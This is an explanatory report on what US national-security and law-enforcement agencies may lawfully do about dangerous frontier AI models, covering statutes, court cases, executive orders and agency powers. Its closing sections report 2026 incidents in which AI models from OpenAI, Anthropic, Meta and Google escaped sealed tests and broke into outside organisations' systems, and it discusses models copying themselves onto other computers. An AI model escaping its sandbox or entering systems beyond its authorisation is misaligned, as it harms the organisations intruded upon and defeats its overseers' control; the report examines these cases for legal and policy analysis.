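# What US national-security agencies may do about dangerous technology, and why they often act in private: the case of frontier AI

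## Which US agencies deal with dangerous technology, and where do their powers come from?

Several US agencies share responsibility for dangerous technology. Intelligence agencies watch what foreign states build. The military and a civilian cyber agency protect government networks, police and prosecutors pursue crimes, and the Department of Commerce controls exports. These agencies now also deal with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models in existence. Some agencies employ specialists who can tell early that a model is dangerous, for instance because it can break into computer networks without human help. But most agencies have no power to make its developer do anything about the danger.

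### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress creates federal agencies by statute, funds them and sets out what they may do. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, explains that agencies are "creatures of statute" and have only the authority that Congress has provided.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, wanted state regulators to follow its method of depreciating equipment. The Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power, and that the commission could not override the states merely because it thought doing so would best serve federal policy.

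"Literally" overstates the rule a little. A later Congressional Research Service legal note pointed out that some agency actions may be lawful without a specific statute, for example where Congress has long gone along with the practice. The rule is strictest for orders to private people. Jonathan Adler's legal paper *The Delegation Doctrine* treats it as axiomatic that an agency needs a grant from Congress before it can make regulations that bind private conduct. An official therefore needs much less legal justification to phone an AI company with a warning than to shut down its model.

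The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress has given a function to a named agency, the executive branch generally cannot transfer it to a different one. This is so even if another agency understands the problem better. The President has more freedom when a statute gives the power to him personally, because he can then choose which officer will use it.

The President also has powers of his own under the Constitution, as head of the executive branch and commander of the armed forces. How far these reach into private business is an old dispute, and courts still approach it with a test that Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), set out in a separate opinion. During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills, so that a strike would not stop production. The companies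 sued and won. The majority found nothing in any statute or in the Constitution that authorised the seizure. Jackson agreed with the result, and sorted presidential actions into three groups:

- **Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication.** The President's power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus all that Congress can delegate. A licence requirement under an export-control statute belongs here.
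- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President must rely on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **Congress has ruled the action out, expressly or by implication.** The President's power is at its "lowest ebb". An order sending the CIA to police an AI company would fall here, because Congress has denied the CIA police powers.

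Jackson called the grouping somewhat over-simplified. He put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided other ways to secure supplies and protect the economy, and Truman had used none of them.

No court has settled how to classify an order to withdraw an AI model when no statute authorises the order. Government lawyers could argue that Congress has left the subject open, so the order falls in the zone of twilight. A company could reply that Congress has already decided, in its laws on exports and defence production, when the government may interfere with private technology, and that the President must act within those laws. The steel case supports the company's argument more, though Congress had legislated about seizing factories in far more detail than it has about AI.

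An appeal to national security would not be enough by itself. Truman's lawyers argued that troops in Korea needed the steel, and Jackson answered that command of the army and navy does not make the President commander of the country's industries. He also rejected a general emergency power. He wrote that the framers knew about emergencies and how easily they serve as a pretext. He thought emergency powers were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them.

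The same limits apply to executive orders, the signed directives through which Presidents often announce technology policy. *Executive Orders* (Kevin Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. A President can use an order to tell agencies how to spend their effort and how to use the discretion they already have, but cannot use it to create a duty for a private company without authority from one of those sources.

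Two orders show the difference between using a statute to direct private firms and instructing the executive branch. In April 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the President put defence-related contracts first and allocate materials, to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. That order could apply to private firms because an act of Congress authorised it. On 29 September 2026 he ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but companies can still use whatever term they like. The Commerce Department announced on its *Super Intelligence* page that it is changing its wording to comply.

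Executive orders are also less permanent than statutes, because a later President can generally revoke them, and they are sometimes less public. The law requires the government to publish most of them in the Federal Register, its official journal, but as Richards notes, the law exempts orders that apply only to federal agencies or their staff.

### Four kinds of work

Suppose a new model can break into bank networks. An intelligence officer would ask whether a foreign government is using it or building one like it. A network defender would check government computers for the same weaknesses and fix them. A criminal investigator would try to find anyone who had used the model to rob a bank. A regulator would decide whether the company that made the model may sell or export it. These officials work under separate laws, and only the regulator's powers apply to the model itself, though news reports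 often call them all "national security officials".

Congress deliberately separated intelligence from policing. The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers, and any internal security role. The Rockefeller Commission's *Legal Analysis*, part of a 1975 inquiry into the CIA's activities inside the United States, attributes this ban to Congress's wish to avoid a national secret police and to protect the FBI's domestic jurisdiction. The ban is still law, and Justia's *2020 US Code* lists it with the duties of the CIA's director.

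The line between foreign intelligence and law enforcement can be hard to find in practice, since a foreign spy may also be a criminal. The Rockefeller Commission looked to the main purpose of the activity. The CIA may not act to prosecute crimes or guard against civil disorder, but it may act within limits for foreign intelligence or its own security, even where the police could have done the same job. The commission also found that the CIA could give police information it had picked up during proper foreign work, and had a duty to do so when the information bore directly on a criminal investigation. So an agency that cannot act on a warning about a technology can lawfully pass it to one that can.

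Some agencies do more than one kind of work. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects classified and military networks, and its director commands US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. The FBI investigates crimes and belongs to the intelligence community, the official group of 18 organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Members of the IC* lists nine of the 18 as part of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

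In June 2026 Horizon, which places technical experts in government jobs, published *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The main government bodies working on AI security differ sharply in what they can require of a private company.

| Agency | What it is for | Kind of work | Can it compel a private company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence, code-making and code-breaking | Intelligence; defending classified and military systems | No general power |
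| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Foreign intelligence, largely from human sources | Intelligence | No; Congress denied it police and subpoena powers |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Leads the intelligence community and sets its priorities | Intelligence | No general power |
| The military | National defence; also a very large buyer of technology | Defending its own systems; military operations | Mainly through contracts; otherwise only where a statute allows it |
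| FBI and Department of Justice | Federal criminal investigation and prosecution | Investigating crimes | Yes, with legal tools such as warrants, subpoenas and criminal charges |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Cyber defence of civilian government; advice to power, water and other vital services | Defending government systems | Not in general; its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies |
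| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export controls on civilian goods with military uses | Regulating commerce | Yes, by requiring a licence to export |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing AI models and helping to write voluntary standards | Technical testing, with no regulatory power | No; it works by agreement |

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. After the September 2026 order on terminology, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most documents from 2026 use the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological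 or chemical weapons.

It is a small office for that job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently begun giving the White House informal reports. Critics fear that politics could now bias or tone down its findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more money and attention.

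### Why frontier AI fits badly

Private companies in the United States build the most capable American models, while much of the national-security system focuses on other countries. For example, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the DNI the lead on intelligence about foreign AI. Horizon notes that the same memorandum directed the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies on protecting their technology. Companies can decline without breaking any rule.

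Timing is another difficulty. A prosecutor normally needs a crime, or at least an attempt or a conspiracy, and a licensing officer needs an export, even if the law defines that word broadly. But a developer can discover a dangerous ability in its own tests of a model, before anyone outside the company has used it. Officials might most want to act during that period, when most of the ordinary legal conditions for acting have not yet been met.

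Congress could close this gap by requiring tests or a licence before release, but it has passed no general law that does so. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, according to ABC News. For frontier models, the government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine certain new models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this stops short of licensing or mandatory clearance, and warns that the review will miss things if big developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the time allowed is too short.

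The administration chose this approach deliberately. In late September it announced an agreement with six leading AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At the time, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised internal controls and independent audits, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as a continued self-regulatory framework. By early November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

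Supporters of this approach can say that it keeps companies talking to the government and moves faster than legislation, which is a real advantage when models change every few months. But it also separates technical judgement from legal power. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as especially capable in cyber operations, but the NSA cannot make a developer hold one back. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian body should do the testing. CAISI would be the obvious choice, but it cannot compel developers either.

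That same month, within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department did compel a developer, using export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. Horizon points out that neither the order nor the memorandum had mentioned export controls, and that BIS's earlier work on AI had centred on hardware such as chips. Congress wrote the export-control power to govern what leaves the country, and the department was now using it to control a product made and sold domestically.

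Agencies' responsibilities for AI are still changing. The Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026, now leads a new centre for sharing information about software weaknesses that AI finds. In October the President announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Coordination may get a warning to the right official sooner, but it does not give that official new powers.

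Three questions remain. What may each agency lawfully do when it learns that a model is dangerous? Why do officials so often act privately, by phone or unpublished letter? And who outside the executive branch can find out what they did, and stop them if they had no right to do it?

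## What can the NSA, the military and CISA order a private company to do?

The NSA, the military and CISA can order a private company to do very little, and none of them can make an AI developer test, change or withdraw a model. Congress has allowed some compulsion in narrow cases. A communications provider may have to help the NSA monitor a foreigner abroad, and an internet provider may have to tell CISA who owns a vulnerable machine. A contractor that runs a classified network for the government must secure it as the government directs. Outside such cases, officials can only try to persuade a company, or share what they know with an agency that has more power.

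### Intelligence agencies

The 1947 ban on CIA police work, as the Rockefeller Commission reprinted it, covers "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". In Justia's copy of the current statute, 50 U.S.C. 3036, the ban names the CIA's director instead of the agency, but according to the government's own *Central Intelligence Agency* page, it applies to both the director and the agency.

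A CIA officer therefore cannot demand a company's documents, search its offices or arrest its staff. The Rockefeller Commission also found that everything the CIA does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. A dangerous model at an American company does not meet that test by itself, though it might if a foreign government were trying to steal it.

The main rules for all the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, are in Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later Presidents amended. The order gives special protection to "US persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, and companies incorporated in the United States, except companies that a foreign government directs and controls. So OpenAI is a US person, as is an American engineer who works there.

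An intelligence agency may collect, keep and share information about a US person only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The information must also fall into a permitted category, such as foreign intelligence or facts the person has agreed to provide. Inside the United States, the agency must use the least intrusive feasible method. The order also bars every intelligence agency except the FBI from searching property in the United States without consent, with a few exceptions, mostly concerning military personnel.

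Under the same order, intelligence agencies may help law enforcement in limited ways. They may take part in investigations of foreign spying, international terrorism and drug trafficking. They may also lend equipment to other federal agencies, share technical knowledge with them, and send experts if their general counsel approves each case. They must report certain possible crimes to the Attorney General. An NSA analyst could, for example, explain to FBI agents how a model broke into a network, but the agents would still need their own legal authority to search the company that built the model.

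### The military

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

During the 1973 siege at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, the military lent vehicles and gave advice to federal police, and courts later had to work out what counts as enforcing the law. One test from those cases is whether the military used power that was regulatory, proscriptive or compulsory. Army hackers who explained a model's abilities to the FBI would probably stay within the law. If they ordered an AI company to switch off its servers, they would be using compulsory power.

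A later statute, 10 U.S.C. 275, requires the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations that bar service members from taking a direct part in searches, seizures, arrests or similar activity, unless another law authorises it. Neighbouring sections of the code let the military share information with the police and lend them equipment.

If US Cyber Command broke into an American company's servers to delete a dangerous model, government lawyers might argue that this was national defence, not law enforcement, so the Posse Comitatus Act did not apply. They would still have to deal with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. No statute authorises the military to seize or destroy a company's model, so they would also face the same problem as Truman's lawyers in the steel case.

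The Insurrection Act, the best-known exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, lets the President send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. He may also send them without a request, for instance if he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order the people responsible to disperse.

Courts have traditionally given Presidents wide latitude to decide whether these conditions exist. But the Act lets troops enforce existing laws and does not create new duties. A company that declines a voluntary safety test has broken no law, so the troops would have nothing to enforce.

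### The NSA and government networks

The NSA's director can give binding orders, but only to the heads of government agencies, and only about national security systems. These are government computer systems that are classified or serve military or intelligence work.

The director's role dates from 1990, when the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems*, usually called National Security Directive 42 or NSD-42, named the director "National Manager" for the security of these systems. It gave the director no authority over the security of any others. Outsiders could not easily check this limit at the time. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, asked for the directive under the Freedom of Information Act in 1990 and received a copy in 1992, with about two paragraphs removed.

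President Biden strengthened the role in January 2022 with the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022), known as NSM-8, which let the director issue emergency directives and longer-lasting ones called binding operational directives. The administration copied this from a power the Department of Homeland Security already had in civilian government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2022).

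President Trump rescinded both NSD-42 and NSM-8 on 12 June 2026 and replaced them with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, which gives the director less power to issue orders than NSM-8 did. The director can still issue emergency directives, but routine directives now come from the Committee on National Security Systems, on which the director has one of four seats. The other members represent the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office, and a National Security Council staff official chairs it. The NSA still has considerable influence because it provides the committee's permanent staff and sets minimum requirements for encryption.

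To issue an emergency directive, the director must know of, or reasonably suspect, a substantial threat to the security of national security systems, or have intelligence that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack them. The director sends the directive to the head of the agency that owns the system, through a senior technology official there. It can require "any lawful action" in how the agency runs that system, such as fixing a flaw or disconnecting a server.

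Private companies are affected when they run such a system for an agency. The National Law Review (2026) advised government contractors that the new framework covers them. But the directive goes to the agency, which then has to make its contractor comply. Suppose the Air Force uses a commercial AI model on a classified network, and the NSA finds that an enemy could take control of the model there. The NSA director could tell the Air Force to disconnect it from that network. The developer could still sell the same model to everyone else.

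### CISA's directives and subpoenas

CISA has a similar role for the rest of the federal government. Under a 2014 statute on federal information security, the Department of Homeland Security can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, which it does through CISA. A typical directive lists software flaws and gives agencies a deadline for fixing them. The statute leaves out national security systems and the systems of the military and the intelligence agencies. CISA encourages private companies to follow its directives too, but they don't have to.

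Executive Order 14409 relies on this power. It told CISA to issue directives for civilian federal systems by 2 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said around the start of June that the agency was preparing a directive on cyber threats that use AI. Such a directive can make government networks harder for a dangerous model to attack, but it cannot affect what the model can do or who has it.

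CISA can demand information from private companies under a power Congress gave it in a defence bill that became law in January 2021. The power is meant to help CISA identify who owns the insecure equipment it finds by scanning the internet. It might find, say, a pump controller at a water plant that anyone can log in to. CISA can see the controller's internet address but often cannot tell whose it is. The internet provider knows, but privacy law may prevent it from telling the government without a legal order.

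If CISA finds a security flaw related to critical infrastructure, such as power or water, and cannot identify the owner itself, it can send the internet provider a subpoena, which is a legal demand for information. The subpoena can ask only for basic details such as the customer's name and address, can cover no more than 20 devices, and cannot be used for home computers or personal phones. If the provider refuses, CISA has to ask the Attorney General to go to court. Once CISA has the name, it must notify the owner within seven days and explain that any further dealings with CISA are voluntary, so the owner can lawfully ignore the warning.

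In 2022, Congress gave CISA another subpoena power, for infrastructure companies that fail to report serious cyber incidents as the agency's rules require. CISA could use this power after an attack involving an AI model, but the subpoena would go to the victim. Neither power lets CISA demand a developer's test results or require the developer to change a model.

### Why Section 702 gives no control over a product

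The intelligence agencies' strongest power over American companies concerns surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications providers. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise the collection for up to a year. A special court sits mostly in secret and reviews the rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect, but it does not approve each target. The government can then direct a provider to hand over a target's messages. The provider can challenge the directive before that court, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can punish it for contempt.

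The agencies use this power to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and the government says the programme contributes to more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The programme is controversial because the agencies also collect many Americans' messages to foreigners.

Section 702 expired in June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but collection has not stopped. McDaniel explained that the law lets collection continue until the court's yearly authorisation ends, and that providers must comply until then. The existing court orders run until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Some lawmakers worried that providers would go to court and stop helping while they waited for a ruling,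 though people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail in the end.

In November Congress was still arguing over whether to renew Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before then, because he expected the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates, who have long wanted to make the government get a warrant, opposed a quick renewal without major reforms.

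Section 702 may let the NSA demand a foreign hacker's conversations with a dangerous AI model if the hacker is using it from abroad. The law applies to communications providers, and an AI company may well count as one, since it stores its customers' messages and Congress widened the definition in 2024. The conversations might be very useful for finding out what the hacker was planning.

The government can demand only the help it needs to collect the communications of a target, who must be a foreigner outside the United States, so this power would not give the NSA control of the model. The developer, as an American company, cannot be a target. It is less clear whether the NSA could make a company alter its software so that the agency could read a target's messages, because the statute requires "assistance" without listing every form it might take. Even if a court allowed this, the change would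 have to serve the surveillance, so the government could not use this power to delay a release or remove a model's hacking skills.

### Help that a company can refuse

Most of what these agencies can do for the safety of frontier AI is voluntary for companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, told several departments to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, partly through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI from theft. The memorandum singles out the threat of malicious distillation, in which someone questions a model repeatedly and uses the answers to build an imitation.

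The help on offer is substantial:

- intelligence about who is trying to attack the company, and how
- joint exercises in which friendly experts attack an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with checking the backgrounds of staff
- joint security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centres
- technical support like that which defence manufacturers receive

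An AI company has good reason to accept, because it probably cannot discover on its own that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its employees. The government also gains by getting to know the company's engineers before an emergency. But the Congressional Research Service, writing about the similar voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, noted that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they build and test their models. It also noted that if sensitive details about many models end up in government systems, those systems become a more attractive target for spies.

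Some experts think companies should have less choice about accepting protection. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) urged Washington to treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". They have a point, because a stolen model could harm people who never dealt with the company that lost it. Still, NSPM-11 does not require any company to accept protection.

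Companies that sell to the military, by contrast, agree to duties in their contracts. NSPM-11 directs the national-security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A company can turn down such a contract, but one that wants the military's business may accept a good deal of control.

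### An example: an unreleased hacking model

Suppose an American company has trained a model but not yet released it. In the company's tests, the model broke into well-defended networks without human help. The NSA learns this by intercepting the messages of foreign spies who have stolen some of the test results.

The NSA could lawfully take these steps:

1. Study the intelligence and report it to the President and other officials. The company is a US person, so analysts have to follow the Attorney General's procedures, and would normally leave its name out of a report unless readers needed it.
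2. Brief the company. Officials could describe the theft, explain why the model worries them and ask for a delay. They could tell classified details only to staff with a security clearance, and would have to prepare a safer version for everyone else.
3. Offer advice and technical help through the AI Security Center. The company could also let the NSA examine the model under the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409.
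4. Protect government systems. The director could order agencies to fix the weaknesses that the model exploits in national security systems, if the threat to those systems was substantial. CISA could do the same for civilian agencies, and could publish advice for everybody else.
5. Refer the theft to the FBI. Agents could then investigate the spies. The company would be the victim in that case, and building the model would not make it a suspect.

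The NSA could not go further and take control of the situation itself:

- It could not search the company's offices or copy the model without permission. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does allow some secret searches inside the United States, but normally a judge must first find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Building a powerful model does not make a company either of these.
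- It could not subpoena the rest of the test results, because no statute gives the NSA's director that power over a developer.
- It could not fine the company for refusing to cooperate. The company would have broken no rule.
- It could not halt the training of the next model, or forbid the release of this one.

If the company decided to release the model anyway, the NSA would have to seek help elsewhere in the government, probably from the Commerce Department through its export controls.

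## When can the FBI and the Justice Department act?

The FBI and federal prosecutors have much stronger powers over a private company than the NSA, the military or CISA do. Agents can search a company's offices and copy its files with a judge's permission, and prosecutors can put the company on trial. But they can use most of these powers only to investigate a suspected crime or to collect foreign intelligence. A developer that builds a dangerous model and keeps it on its own servers has usually given them no reason to do either.

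### What investigators have to show

FBI agents need little justification to start asking questions, but they need more as their methods become more intrusive.

| Tool | What the government must show | Who decides | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI assessment | A legitimate purpose, such as preventing crime or spying; no evidence of a crime | The FBI | Reading public material, using informants, asking for voluntary interviews |
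| Grand jury subpoena | Possible relevance to a criminal investigation | A prosecutor; a judge if the recipient objects | Demanding documents and testimony |
| National security letter | Relevance to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying | A senior FBI official | Demanding basic customer and billing records, but not the content of messages |
| Search warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence, proceeds or tools of a crime in a particular place | A judge | Searching the place and seizing or copying what the warrant lists |
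| Foreign-intelligence order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Secret searches and interception of messages |
| Indictment | Probable cause that the accused committed a crime | At least 12 members of a grand jury | A criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt |

The FBI could open an assessment after hearing that foreign spies were interested in an AI company's new model. Agents could ask to interview the company's engineers, but the engineers could refuse.

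A grand jury subpoena is harder to resist. Prosecutors issue it in the name of the grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether to bring charges. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge should cancel such a subpoena as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that the records will help the investigation. A prosecutor who suspected a crime at an AI company could therefore probably get its test results, which the NSA and CISA cannot demand. Grand jurors and prosecutors must keep the matter secret, but the company can usually talk about the subpoena. By contrast, the FBI can often forbid a company to disclose that it has received a national security letter.

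Agents can get a warrant to search a company that is not a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that police could search a student newspaper for photographs of an assault, though nobody accused the newspaper of taking part. If a thief used an AI model to break into a bank, agents could likewise get a warrant for the AI company's records of his conversations with the model.

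Courts have not settled whether they can make a company change its product to help an investigation. In 2016 a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. A judge in New York refused a similar request that year.

None of these tools lets the FBI order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it from sale. After a conviction, a court can fine a company and put it on probation for up to five years, under conditions that might include better safeguards. The main federal hacking law also requires convicted hackers to forfeit property they used in the crime. That might include a copy of a model, though no court has decided the point.

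### Warrants to delete malicious software

The FBI has used search warrants to delete software from private computers without asking the owners first. Since December 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts, if the FBI is investigating criminal damage to the computers. The Justice Department has announced several such operations, including three against software it linked to hackers in China.

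In early 2021 hackers broke into servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email system, and left behind small programs called web shells so that they could return. A federal judge in Houston allowed the FBI to enter the servers through the web shells, copy the shells as evidence and delete them. The FBI did this on hundreds of computers. When the Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April 2021, agents were still trying to notify the owners, by email or through their internet providers. The FBI had not fixed the flaws that let the hackers in, so the owners still had to.

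In December 2023, the FBI acted against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that worked for the Chinese government. The group had taken over hundreds of old routers in American homes and small offices to hide its attacks on vital services. A court in the same Texas district allowed the FBI to delete the malicious software and block the routers from contacting the hackers again. Owners could undo the block by restarting their routers, but most would not have known about it. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024, while the FBI was notifying the owners.

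In a larger operation, the FBI removed PlugX, a program that spies on Windows computers, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It used a method found by French police and the security company Sekoia to make the program delete itself. A federal court in Philadelphia authorized the removals through nine warrants, the first issued in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced the operation eleven days after the last warrant expired and was then notifying owners through their internet providers, so some may have waited months to learn that the FBI had accessed their computers.

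The rules require agents to make reasonable efforts to notify the owner, but a judge can let them delay, which is sensible if early notice would warn the hackers. However, only the government appears before the judge, and an owner who might object finds out only after the work is done. The operations caused little public controversy because the FBI tested its commands beforehand and few people want to keep a foreign spy's software.

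These warrants would be most useful against an AI model that had copied itself onto other people's computers. The FBI could ask a judge for permission to delete the copies, much as it deleted PlugX. It would not need to name a suspect, but it would have to be investigating a violation of the part of the hacking law that covers damage to computers. That could be difficult if nobody had meant the model to spread, because every offence in that part requires some intent. The copy on the developer's own servers would be harder to reach, because the developer owns it and wants to keep it, and agents would need probable cause to connect it with a crime.

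### Why building a dangerous model is not a crime

Congress has banned making or possessing some dangerous things. It is a federal crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful reason for the type and quantity, or to make a device knowing that its design makes it mainly useful for secretly intercepting conversations. No federal law bans making or possessing AI models that can hack. A law based on what a device is mainly useful for would also fit general-purpose models poorly, since most people use them for ordinary work.

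Prosecutors can charge people who make tools with the intent to help criminals. Taylor Huddleston, an American programmer, wrote a program called NanoCore that let its users take control of other people's computers, and he sold it to hackers. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and went to prison. His conduct was criminal because he intended to help the hackers, and the government would have to prove the same intent against an AI developer.

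At a congressional hearing in September 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel similarly suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act" (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) also directs the Attorney General to prioritize action against people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not create a new crime.

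### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, 18 U.S.C. 1030. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information from a protected computer. If a model enters a system that nobody told it to enter, prosecutors can easily prove most of these elements, but they will have difficulty finding a person who had the intent.

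A "protected computer" includes practically any computer connected to the internet, and a person can obtain information just by reading it. Authorisation can be harder to judge. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The gate to a company's private servers is normally down, so a model that gets into them has no authorisation.

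The law applies to a "person", which it defines to include individuals, companies and other legal entities. An AI model is none of these, so prosecutors cannot charge it. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer who has worked on many hacking cases, made this point to TechCrunch and added that an AI agent is not like an employee, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's article.

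A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a human tester at OpenAI had broken into another firm to finish a task, prosecutors could have charged both the tester and OpenAI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the summer's hacks, they "would read like a criminal indictment". His comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but an indictment would still need a real person with the required intent.

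That could be a user who told the model to attack, in which case the law would apply as it does to any other hacking tool. It could also be an engineer who ran a test knowing that it would send the model into someone else's system. An engineer who believed that the test was sealed off would have a strong defence. Johnson (2026) explained in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be considering a charge under the present law.

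Some lawyers think a company could lose this defence after repeated incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, argued to Johnson that only the first company could say it had not known what its models might do. But knowing about a risk usually doesn't amount to intending the result, unless the result is practically certain. A company that kept running the same test after its model had escaped several times would be much easier to convict than one that fixed the known problem and then ran into a new one.

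Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes reckless damage only if the accused entered the computer intentionally. Without intentional entry, prosecutors would have to use another law or persuade a court to treat extreme carelessness as intent.

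### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The FBI declined to comment two days later, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation, but it may have opened one privately, since it often does not confirm its investigations.

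The announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations.

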